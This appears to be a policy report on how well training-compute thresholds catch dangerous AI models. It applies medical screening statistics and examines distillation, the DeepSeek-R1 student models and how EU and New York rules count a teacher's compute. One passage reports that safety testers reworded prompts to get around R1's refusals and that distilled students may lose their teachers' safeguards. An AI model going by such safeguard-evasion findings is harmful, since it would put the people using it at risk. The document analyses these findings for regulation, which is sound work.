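The Begg–Greenes correction depends on a similar assumption, which statisticians call "missing at random". Among models with the same screening result, dangerous ones must be just as likely to be evaluated as harmless ones. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) points out that researchers can't test this assumption with the data they have, because the test would require the missing data.

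The unflagged AI models that evaluators test are probably not representative of all unflagged models, though the direction of the bias isn't obvious. Evaluators may pick a model because something about it worries them. Dangerous models are then over-represented in the sample, and correcting for verification bias makes the screen look worse than it is. Or evaluators may pick models that are famous, easy to download and simple to test with existing question sets, and so overlook a specialised tool that matters more.

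Arifin and Yusof describe an extension of the method that replaces the assumption with a range of guesses. In the invented example, if a dangerous unflagged model was three times as likely to be evaluated as a harmless one, one dangerous model in ten would suggest only about six among the 160, and a sensitivity of 78%. If it was a third as likely, there would be about 40, and the sensitivity would be 33%. On the heart scan data, a method that lets the choice of patients depend on the disease itself gives 71%, compared with 82% from the Begg–Greenes correction.

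### Classes that nobody evaluates

The correction cannot be applied to a class in which nobody has evaluated any unflagged model. For such a class, d₀ and v₀ are both zero, so d₀/v₀, the rate that the correction scales up, is undefined.

A regulator may not notice this if it pools all the classes together. Suppose 40 of the 160 unflagged models are biological design tools, and the ten models the evaluators examined all came from the other 120. Those 120 then contain an estimated 12 dangerous models. The pooled formula also applies the 10% rate to the 40 biological tools, which adds four more, giving a sensitivity of 56% again. But the evaluators have learned nothing about biological tools. The screen's sensitivity could be anywhere from 28% (20/72), if all 40 are dangerous, to 63% (20/32), if none are, and the evidence fits every value in that range equally well. Chance in the sample of ten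 adds further uncertainty.

An estimate from outside the screening data could narrow this range, but more evaluations of conventional models would not. Arifin and Yusof mention a method that estimates how common a disease is in the whole population, for use in medical studies where doctors check nobody who tested negative. If a regulator knew that there were 50 dangerous models in total, the 20 it had caught would mean a sensitivity of 40%. It is hard to see where that total would come from at present. Reports of harm might give a minimum, but a dangerous model can exist for a long time before anyone misuses it.

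Verification bias can also hide a spectrum effect. If evaluators examine only flagged models and a few conventional ones below the threshold, they leave the dangerous models in the other classes out of the calculation. Measured sensitivity then stays near 95%, the rate for conventional models, while true sensitivity falls towards 44%, so a regulator could repeat its study every year without detecting the decline.

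### Where the analogy strains

Medicine usually has a reference test that most doctors accept, such as a laboratory culture or a biopsy, but AI has no agreed test for "dangerous". *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes several competing definitions. A model could count as dangerous because of what it can do, because of the estimated risk of harm, or because it could help bring about one of a list of intolerable outcomes. The same model might be dangerous under one definition and not under another, so a screen's sensitivity depends on the definition, and a regulator at least has to say which one it is using.

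The available tests also miss some dangerous models. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a proposal for official lists of AI models, says that the tools to demonstrate a model's safety do not yet exist. The effect on the sensitivity estimate depends on whether evaluators miss the same share of dangerous models in the flagged and unflagged groups. Suppose they never raise a false alarm but recognise only 80% of the dangerous models in each group. In the invented example, the screen would then have caught 25 dangerous models and missed 20, and its sensitivity would still be 56%. But evaluators will probably spend more time on flagged models and get more help from their developers. If they recognise 80% of the dangerous models in the flagged group and only 40% in the unflagged group, the screen would have caught 25 and missed 40, and its sensitivity would be 38%.

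De Groot and colleagues call the medical version of this differential verification. In one of their examples, patients who failed a simple test for a broken elbow got an X-ray, while most of those who passed got a phone call about a week later. Treating the call as equal to an X-ray made the test look better at ruling out fractures than it was. A regulator would make a similar mistake if it tested flagged models in a laboratory and assumed unflagged ones were safe because nobody had reported an accident.

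The wording of the EU law also invites "incorporation bias", which Kohn, Carpenter and Newman list among the common errors in medical studies in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. This bias occurs when the result of a test forms part of the diagnosis it is supposed to predict. If someone measured how well the EU threshold identifies models in the systemic-risk class, it would score very well, largely because the threshold put them there. To avoid this, evaluators have to define danger without using training compute.

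Unlike patients, who don't choose their kind of tumour, developers can also respond to the test, because they know the threshold before they choose a training method. Cohere warns that thresholds could give developers an incentive to game them. The mix of models could shift even without bad intent, because developers already have good commercial reasons to want small, cheap models, and avoiding the cost of compliance would be another. The shares w_k therefore partly depend on the screen, so a sensitivity measured before a law takes effect may not hold afterwards.

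Finally, medical studies can treat patients as more or less independent, but AI models are few and many of them are related. A dozen small models may all have learned from the same large one, and if that teacher has a dangerous ability, several of its students may have it too. A good random sample would still describe this year's models fairly, because the random draw doesn't depend on the models being unrelated. It would be a poor guide to next year's models, because one new teacher could change many of them at once. A regulator must also decide whether to count twenty slightly altered copies of one model as twenty models or as one, which could change the result considerably.

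### Sampling the unflagged models

The most direct remedy is to evaluate a random sample of unflagged models. Tang and colleagues developed their method for software that searches hospital records for patients with a certain condition. Reviewers read the full file of every patient the software flags and of a random sample of the rest, then scale up the number of misses in the sample, much as Begg and Greenes would. Because the sample is random, the reviewers do not have to assume that the choice of files was unrelated to the condition. Tang and colleagues tested the method on software that detects the return of breast cancer, using 3,336 patients and between 125 and 175 files from patients the software had not flagged.

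For AI, the regulator should draw a separate sample from each class. Even a small sample helps a great deal where there was none before. If evaluators examined eight of the 40 biological tools at random and found none dangerous, there could still be as many as 13 dangerous tools among the 40, by the formula that Tang and colleagues use when a sample contains no misses. The range for the screen's overall sensitivity would then narrow from 28–63% to 44–63%, if the estimate for the other classes is right.

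Eight clean results are far from proof of safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares current AI testing to early drug approvals, when regulators took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence that a drug was safe. It argues that before running a test, evaluators should work out what claims its result would support.

A precise figure for the screen as a whole requires many more evaluations. In the example with 160 unflagged models, if one in ten is dangerous, a random sample of 40 would give a confidence interval of roughly 36% to 74%. A sample of 80, half of all the unflagged models, would narrow it only to about 44% to 67%. A regulator with a limited budget could start with a small pilot and then put most of the remaining evaluations into the classes where the pilot found misses. In the simulations by Tang and colleagues, this made the estimate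 more precise when the misses were concentrated in a few groups, but made little difference when there was only weak evidence of where they were. Structural misses should be concentrated in particular classes, so the approach looks promising here.

Whichever plan the regulator picks, every model needs a known, nonzero chance of selection, so the regulator needs a list to draw from. The registries proposed in *AI Model Registries* could supply one. A list of general-purpose models under the EU definition would leave out most biological design tools, which would again have no chance of selection. The regulator also has to assign each model to one class before seeing any results. This takes some care because the classes overlap; for example, a small model can learn from a larger one and also use a lot of computation when it runs.

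Evaluators can test a model with published parameters without asking anyone. For a closed model, they need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access. If developers could refuse, those with something to hide would be the most likely to, so the sample would no longer be random.

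## Small models distilled from large ones

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Epoch AI notes that Meta trained the small and medium-sized models in its Llama 4 family this way, with a larger model called Behemoth as the teacher.

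Distillation is older than compute thresholds. In 2019, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's language model BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. In 2023, Microsoft trained Orca on step-by-step explanations written by GPT-4. Teachers have become far stronger since then, so their students could gain stronger abilities too. Whether a student is concerning depends on how much of its teacher's ability it acquires.

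### Three ways to learn from a teacher

In ordinary pre-training, a model predicts the next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The model learns from the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" that Canberra should be more likely, but not whether Sydney would have been a more sensible guess than Tuesday.

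A teacher can supply that information, because it too gives every token a probability. The student then trains to match all of those probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss at one position in the text as

L = −τ² × Σ_a p_T(a) × log p_S(a)

The sum runs over every token *a* in the vocabulary. p_T(a) and p_S(a) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for that token, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

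Temperature controls how much the teacher's less likely options count in the student's training. A language model computes a raw score for each token, divides the scores by the temperature τ, and converts the results into probabilities. If the teacher's scores for three tokens are 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. A temperature of 2 gives 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks the alternatives. A higher temperature also weakens the training signal, and the factor τ² compensates for this. In the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, a temperature of 1 produced the best students.

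To train a student on the teacher's probabilities, a developer needs them for the whole vocabulary, and usually has to run the teacher to get them. The two models normally need the same vocabulary. A company that sells access to its model over the internet typically gives customers the text and at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so this form of distillation mostly happens within one company or with a teacher whose parameters are public.

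A simpler method needs only the teacher's text. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, throws away bad answers, and fine-tunes the student on the rest with the ordinary training loss. This works between any two models, whoever owns them.

Both methods train the student on text it did not write, so when it later makes a mistake, it may end up in a situation that none of its examples covered. In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student attempts the task first. The teacher then computes a probability for each token of the attempt, and the algorithm moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This again requires access to the teacher's probabilities. In a cruder version that needs only the teacher's outputs, the teacher grades the attempt or writes a corrected one.

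### The students of DeepSeek-R1

The six student models that DeepSeek released with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 are among the best documented. Newer small models are stronger, but their developers seldom publish which teacher they used or how much training data it generated. DeepSeek published the amount of data, the students' scores and a comparison with reinforcement learning on the same small model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) still discusses the R1 students as an example of distillation by fine-tuning.

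DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training set of 804,745 examples, averaging about 5,400 tokens each. More than three quarters of the examples are reasoning questions with answers. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several answers to each question, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The rest of the set covers writing, factual questions and other general tasks, and partly reuses V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, going through the examples two or three times. It did not use reinforcement learning on these models, although it expected that doing so would improve them substantially.

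The table gives scores in per cent. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of easier mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
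| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning without a teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

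The 32-billion-parameter student and the model trained by reinforcement learning started from the same Qwen model. The reinforcement-learning model made over five million attempts at problems (more than 10,000 steps with 512 attempts each), but it scored 25 points lower on AIME than the student, which was trained on about 800,000 finished examples. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones.

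Far fewer examples can be enough. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes an experiment with the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and only 920 examples, which were R1's answers to the AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. Training on these examples could also beat reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. Since 920 solutions are unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics, it probably learned the mathematics in pre-training and learned from the examples how to work through a long problem, check its steps and start again after a mistake. If so, a student depends on its own pre-training as well as on its teacher, and a very weak base model would gain less.

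### Why the student's count is low

Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student took very little computation. The examples total about 4.3 billion tokens, or roughly 9 to 13 billion over two or three passes. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Alibaba says it pre-trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which puts this model's pre-training at 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP at most. Distillation therefore added less than a thousandth to the total. The model's training compute was practically the same before and after distillation, at about a third of the EU threshold.

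The students' training-compute counts are low partly because they have fewer parameters, so each token takes less computation to process. The teacher's developer had also already done the search for successful attempts. Reinforcement learning uses most of its computation on attempts, many of which fail, and the students were trained only on those that succeeded. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning runs for R1 and its experimental predecessor took about 142,000 chip-hours, while creating the fine-tuning examples took about 5,000.

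Busbridge and colleagues give a formula for the whole cost when a student learns from probabilities. In simplified form it is

C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher. D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on, and D_T is the number the teacher trained on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is that used by the teacher to calculate probabilities for the student's text, and the third is that used to train the teacher.

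A hypothetical student model with 3 billion parameters, trained on one trillion tokens, uses 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Its teacher has 300 billion parameters and trained on ten trillion tokens, which took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Computing the teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens takes another 6 × 10^23 FLOP, over thirty times as much as training the student. The student's own training is about a thousandth of the total. How much of the teacher's compute a law should add to the student's count is a separate question.

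Like its students, R1 was below the EU threshold, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding all of that compute to the 32-billion-parameter student's count would give about 7.5 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold. The R1 students are good evidence of how much ability can transfer, but a student of a much larger teacher would better illustrate how much compute the count can miss.

### Limits on what distillation saves

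Distillation's advantage appears much smaller when the teacher's compute is included. Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured the average next-token loss on real text, where lower is better, and compared students with models of the same size trained directly on the text.

With enough data or compute, ordinary training always caught up with distillation. Distillation was more efficient only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and if the student's training compute stayed below a threshold that rose with the student's size. A developer that has no teacher and wants a single small model would do better to spend all its compute on training that model directly.

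A student model trained with little compute depends on a teacher trained with much more. This gives some support to the view that regulators should watch the largest training runs first, because the teacher may well be above the threshold. But the screen would then flag the teacher's developer, and the student may belong to someone else.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that a stronger teacher doesn't always make a better student. Their scaling law predicts the student's loss as

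L_S = L_T + g × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. The part in brackets shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more tokens, which brings the student's loss closer to the teacher's. The factor *g* depends on the teacher's loss and on how well the student would have done without a teacher. It grows as the teacher improves, because a very good teacher's predictions are harder for a small model to imitate.

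A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. The student benefits up to a point, but beyond that point it does worse than if it had learned from a weaker teacher. This effect is known as the capacity gap. It depends on how much better the teacher learns than the student does, rather than on their difference in size. In these experiments, the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

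A developer can avoid the damage by choosing a weaker teacher, but then a small student stops benefiting from progress at the frontier. If the same pattern holds for reasoning and other advanced skills, distillation can give a model of a given size only so much ability, which limits how far below a threshold a dangerous student could be. Whether the pattern does hold for those skills is very uncertain, because the experiments measured the prediction of ordinary web text, used models that were small even in 2025, and did not involve students learning from written solutions. The six R1 students all had the same teacher, so their results can't show whether a weaker one would have suited the smallest of them better.

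### How close a student comes to its teacher

Claims that a student model equals its teacher usually rest on a few benchmarks, and the measured gap depends heavily on which ones are used. The 32-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 scored three points below it on MATH-500, but that test was nearly too easy for both models, which hides differences. The gap was about nine points on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, and in Codeforces programming contests the student's rating was 1,691 against R1's 2,029.

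The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, shows how uneven the transfer can be. It scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME and had a higher Codeforces rating (954 against 759), but it did much worse on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. It got 33.8% on GPQA Diamond's four-option science questions, where guessing would give 25%. The weak science score isn't surprising, since mathematics and code make up about 92% of the text in the training set and science only about 1%. Science questions also require many facts, and a model with few parameters has less room to store them.

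Even the AIME comparison is rough. The 2024 competition had 30 problems, so the seven-point gap between R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student is about two problems. DeepSeek filtered its own training data to remove text that overlapped with the tests, but it could not control what Alibaba and Meta used to pre-train the students' base models. Some of the students' scores may therefore be a little too high.

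DeepSeek's published results for the students cover only mathematics, science and programming, so they do not show how well the students recall facts, handle long documents or carry out tasks with many steps. Heavy fine-tuning on a few subjects can also erode a model's earlier skills, and these tests would not reveal that loss.

A student can make up some of the difference by using more compute to answer. The 7-billion-parameter student's AIME score rose from 55.5% to 83.3% when DeepSeek had it answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. That is above R1's score for a single attempt, though R1 reached 86.7% with voting.

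For a regulator, the relevant standard is whether a student can do something dangerous, not whether it equals its teacher. A student with most of its teacher's ability may exceed the dangerous level if the teacher is far beyond it, but probably falls short if the teacher has only just reached it.

### Refusals and other safeguards

Companies train their models to refuse certain requests, but a student may not learn to do the same. Anthropic argues that models built by distilling a rival's system without permission are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". It gives no measurements and has a commercial interest in the matter, but the claim is plausible because a student learns from the examples its developer selects. If these are solved mathematics and programming problems, they contain hardly any refusals to imitate.

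Busbridge and colleagues warn of the opposite problem with biases, which they expect a student to inherit from its teacher even when the data is unbiased. They did not test this either. Both expectations could be right, because a bias may affect everything the teacher produces, while the teacher refuses only particular requests. A developer that wanted the refusals could include them in the training data.

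Some safeguards are separate from the teacher model. DeepSeek runs R1 with a "risk control system" that checks conversations in its own service. In the company's safety tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of questions without this system and 8.5% with it. When the testers reworded the questions to get around refusals, the rates were 85.9% without it and 4.3% with it. Neither a student trained on R1's answers nor a downloaded copy of R1 includes this system. DeepSeek advises developers who use open models to add comparable controls.

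A student model can be less capable than its teacher and still be riskier to release. A safety evaluation of the teacher doesn't show whether the student is safe, because the student refuses different requests and often has different filters.

### Students of another company's model

A company that distils its own model knows how much compute it used to train the teacher. In 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models, whose owners generally do not disclose how much compute they used.

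In February, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers, a way of teaching another model that needs only Claude's outputs. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, placed the accusation in a long-running debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice.

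The White House followed in April with a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He wrote that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But he also wrote that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). This is consistent with the results for the models distilled from R1, which came closest to R1 on the easiest test.

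In a joint advisory on 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and said that billions of tokens had been extracted over millions of interactions since late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop.

China rejected the accusations. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited the country's progress to "technological self-reliance" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). DeepSeek had earlier denied that R1's success depended on training on rivals' outputs (Scientific American, *Secrets of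 DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*).

The published figures don't show how much the accused companies gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The volume of text is also a poor guide to its effect. Billions of tokens would be a tiny share of a pre-training run, but the R1 students needed only 4.3 billion. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the number of examples in the R1 students' training set, but more than 160 times the 920 that were enough in the smaller experiment.

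A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one that it can access only through a paid service. The developer usually doesn't know how many parameters the larger model has, how many tokens it was trained on, or whether it was itself distilled from a still larger model. So a developer could keep perfect records of its own computation and still be unable to report how much was used to train the larger model.

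## How much of the teacher's compute to count

A law can add all, some or none of a teacher's computation to its student's count, and the choice can change the total more than two-hundredfold. In a hypothetical case, a teacher with 400 billion parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Its student has 8 billion parameters and trains on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

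In the lean version of the case, the teacher processes each of the student's 5 trillion tokens once, which takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. In the selective version, the teacher writes 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer keeps the best 5 trillion.

| Rule | Figure for the student | EU threshold, 10^25 | New York and California threshold, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the student's training only | 2.4 × 10^23 | Missed | Missed |
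| Add the production of training data | 4.2 × 10^24 lean, 1.6 × 10^25 selective | Missed if lean, caught if selective | Missed |
| Add the teacher's whole training as well | 5.2 × 10^25 lean, 6.4 × 10^25 selective | Caught | Missed |
| Cover any student of a covered teacher | The teacher's 4.8 × 10^25 | Caught | Missed |
| Lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models | 2.4 × 10^23, student's training only | Missed | Missed |
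| Cover students of covered teachers above a set cost | About $500,000, against a $5 million minimum | Missed | Missed |

The last column contains only misses, partly because this teacher's training compute is below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If it were above, adding all of it to the student's total or covering all the teacher's students would catch the student under that threshold too.

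### Counting only the student's training

New York's amended law comes close to the simplest rule. Its count, like California's, includes the original training run and the developer's later modifications, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The definition contains nothing about teachers or synthetic data. Because it lists what the count "shall include", someone could argue that other computation counts too. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act, so it might be able to settle the question.

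Counting only the student's training compute is easy, because every figure comes from the developer's own records and no operation is counted for two models. But the total is least informative when distillation works best, because the teacher's compute has then replaced most of the compute the student would otherwise have needed.

The EU also counts only the student's training when deciding whether a model is general-purpose, because the European Commission's guidelines include only computation that directly updates the model's parameters. The student's 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP is above the 10^23 threshold, so its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Whether the provider must also evaluate the model for systemic risk depends mainly on the cumulative count.

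### Adding the production of training data

The cumulative count is broader and, under paragraph 120 of the guidelines, includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples that the provider discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the ten.

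The student's total is therefore 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP in the lean version, less than half the threshold. In the selective version it is 1.6 × 10^25, and the provider must notify the Commission. The total passes 10^25 once the teacher has generated about 12 trillion tokens, of which the developer discards roughly three in five. Two students of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, can fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one developer discarded more of the teacher's output. Counting discarded tokens makes some sense because selection usually improves the data, but their number is a poor measure of the improvement.

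In the lean version, the teacher only adds probabilities to existing text, so it is unclear whether its passes count as computation "used to generate the data" under paragraph 120. The Commission's general rule is that any computation that contributed to the model's capabilities counts. This suggests including the passes, and none of the listed exceptions covers them.

The boundary between what counts and what doesn't is also odd, because discarded samples count but failed experiments in generating synthetic data don't. A developer that generates a trillion tokens, finds them useless and drops them all may leave out the compute used to generate them, but if it trains on the best 1%, it should count the compute for the whole trillion.

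Counting the compute used to produce training data makes almost no difference for students that learn from a small set of examples. Generating the 4.3 billion tokens used to train DeepSeek's R1 students takes R1 about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Even if DeepSeek threw away nine answers for every one it kept, the total would be 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the base model of the largest Qwen student.

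### The exceptions in paragraph 122

Paragraph 122 of the guidelines lists the exceptions, including public synthetic data and the training of parent models (the guidelines' term for teachers). The teacher's 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore not included in the student's count in either version of the case.

The exception for parent models fits poorly with the general rule, because the teacher's training contributed to what the student can do. The guidelines don't explain the exception. It may exist because a provider using another company's model seldom knows how much compute was used to train it.

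The EU AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, contained neither exception. It counted synthetic data whether it was public or private, and contained nothing about parent models. It counted only activities that were part of the model's training or fed directly into it, so a regulator could have argued either way about a teacher's training. The final text settled this in the provider's favour.

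A student's compute count can be much higher if it reuses the teacher's parameters than if it reuses only the teacher's outputs. Under paragraph 121, a provider that starts a model from existing parameters should include the compute that trained them. Some developers make a small model by cutting parts out of a large one and then distilling the large model into what remains. Such a student starts from the teacher's parameters, so the teacher's 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP would seem to count in full. In the lean version, a student of the same size that started from random parameters would count only 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, even if the two performed equally well.

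### Adding the teacher's whole training

Including the teacher's training raises the student's total to 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the lean version. This is the full compute total in Busbridge and colleagues' formula, and it comes closer than the other counts to all the compute that went into the student.

Counting all of the teacher's compute gives a total that is much too high as a guide to the student's capability. A model with 8 billion parameters can't do what a model trained from scratch with 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP can do. Students with very different capabilities would also have similar totals. If the same teacher trained a model with 10 million parameters to complete words on a phone keyboard, that model's total would also be at least 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

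If the teacher's training compute is above the threshold, adding it to the student's always puts the student above the threshold too. Adding the compute then has the same result as covering every student of a covered teacher, but takes more calculation. The two rules differ only when the teacher is below the threshold and the sum is above it, as with a teacher trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a student trained with 2 × 10^24.

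### Covering every student of a covered teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest applying the law to any student whose teacher was above the threshold, whatever the student's own compute. The regulator then needs to know only whether the teacher crossed the threshold and whether the developer distilled it. This would catch a student trained on a few hundred thousand well-chosen examples, but counting the compute used to produce those examples would not.

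The rule also flags harmless students, such as the keyboard model. This would matter less in the EU, because a provider could rebut the presumption by showing that its student is far weaker than the most advanced models. The rule also misses students of teachers like R1, which was capable but below the threshold.

Defining a student model is harder. A training set might consist entirely of teacher-written examples or contain only one in a million. The law could set a minimum share of teacher-written text, but the R1 students learned a great deal from examples that made up a tiny fraction of their total training data. It could instead count a model as a student only if its abilities are similar to its teacher's. Somebody would then have to test the model to find out whether the law applied, but a compute screen is meant to select models before testing.

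### In-house students and the model's lifecycle

The EU guidelines may already cover some in-house students in another way, by treating them as the same model as their teacher. Paragraph 23 lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so the Commission interprets "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and any development by the same provider "downstream of this large pre-training run" is part of the same model.

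If an in-house student is downstream of its teacher's pre-training run, the two are legally one model. The teacher in the invented case is above 10^25 FLOP, so the student would be in the systemic-risk class without a separate compute count. The provider's duty to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's lifecycle would also cover the student.

If the student has its own pre-training, there is a good argument against this reading. The guidelines define a large pre-training run as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds a model's general capabilities. The student's training on 5 trillion tokens fits that description, so it seems to begin its own lifecycle. Paragraph 122 also distinguishes the parent model from "the concerned model". If in-house students were always the same model as their teachers, much of the exception for parent training would be pointless. The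 exception does apply "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", but the case where they coincide could simply be a model that learns from its own outputs.

The April 2025 draft was clearer. It counted the result of another large pre-training run by the same company as a distinct model. A smaller modification could also create a distinct model if it used more than a third of the relevant compute threshold and, for systemic-risk duties, significantly changed the systemic risk. The final guidelines dropped both tests for a provider's own models and added the reference to distillation. These changes make the broad reading more plausible, but a company could reasonably contest that reading.

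Paragraph 23 probably covers a student that is cut out of the teacher and then distilled, since its parameters come from the teacher's pre-training run. For a student pre-trained separately, as in the invented case, the narrower reading seems more likely. Paragraph 23 doesn't cover students of another company's model, because it applies only to development by the provider or on its behalf.

### A threshold ten times lower

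Pistillo and Villalobos also propose lowering the threshold for distilled models to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 FLOP in the United States, because distillation can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. Regulators would then treat a distilled model like an equally capable model trained from scratch. This would also work when the teacher is below the standard threshold.

The evidence for a factor of ten is thin. Orca's training compute was a tenth of ChatGPT's, TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, and MiniMA took a fiftieth of its teacher's compute. These figures compare student models with their teachers, but the proposal depends on how much compute an equally capable model would need without a teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos plot one comparison of that kind, in which the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. Other figures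 near ten come from older work on reinforcement-learning agents. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that none of these experiments was designed to measure savings in compute.

The invented student's own 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP would still be below the lowered EU threshold of 10^24. The present threshold of 10^25 would have to fall by a factor of about 42 to catch it. If the EU lowered the threshold to 10^24 and also kept counting data production, the lean version's total of 4.2 × 10^24 would exceed it, so the two rules together would catch a student that either alone would miss.

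The lower threshold would also cover the 32-billion-parameter R1 student, whose training compute totals about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Qwen model it started from has almost the same total but would not be covered unless it also counted as distilled. The rule can therefore separate two models that differ in ability despite having nearly equal compute, which an ordinary threshold can't do.

At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10^24 FLOP and concluded that regulators could manage the extra work. They added that distillation takes few enough resources that the number could grow considerably, since a team of six made Orca. The growth would depend heavily on how a student model is defined. If any use of model-written text in training made a model a student, the lower threshold could apply to nearly all new models.

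### New York's deleted clause

New York briefly combined the covered-teacher rule with a minimum cost for the student. Under the version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, a distilled model counted as a frontier model if its teacher had used more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million, and the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

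"Compute cost" covered only the final training run, at average American cloud prices. If an H100 chip costs $3 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, the hypothetical student would take about 167,000 chip-hours and cost $500,000. That is a tenth of the $5 million minimum, which would pay for about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the teacher ran alongside the student during the final training run, its passes might count too, which would raise the cost in the lean version to about $9 million. At the same price, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter R1 student would cost about $4,000.

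A minimum cost excludes the keyboard model, but it also excludes the cheapest capable students, which a compute count is most likely to miss. The definition of distillation excluded others. It covered only supervised learning, in which a model imitates given answers, so it might not have applied when a teacher graded the student's own attempts. It also required the student to be smaller than its teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", so the developer of an 8-billion-parameter model could have argued that the model's capabilities fell well short of its teacher's.

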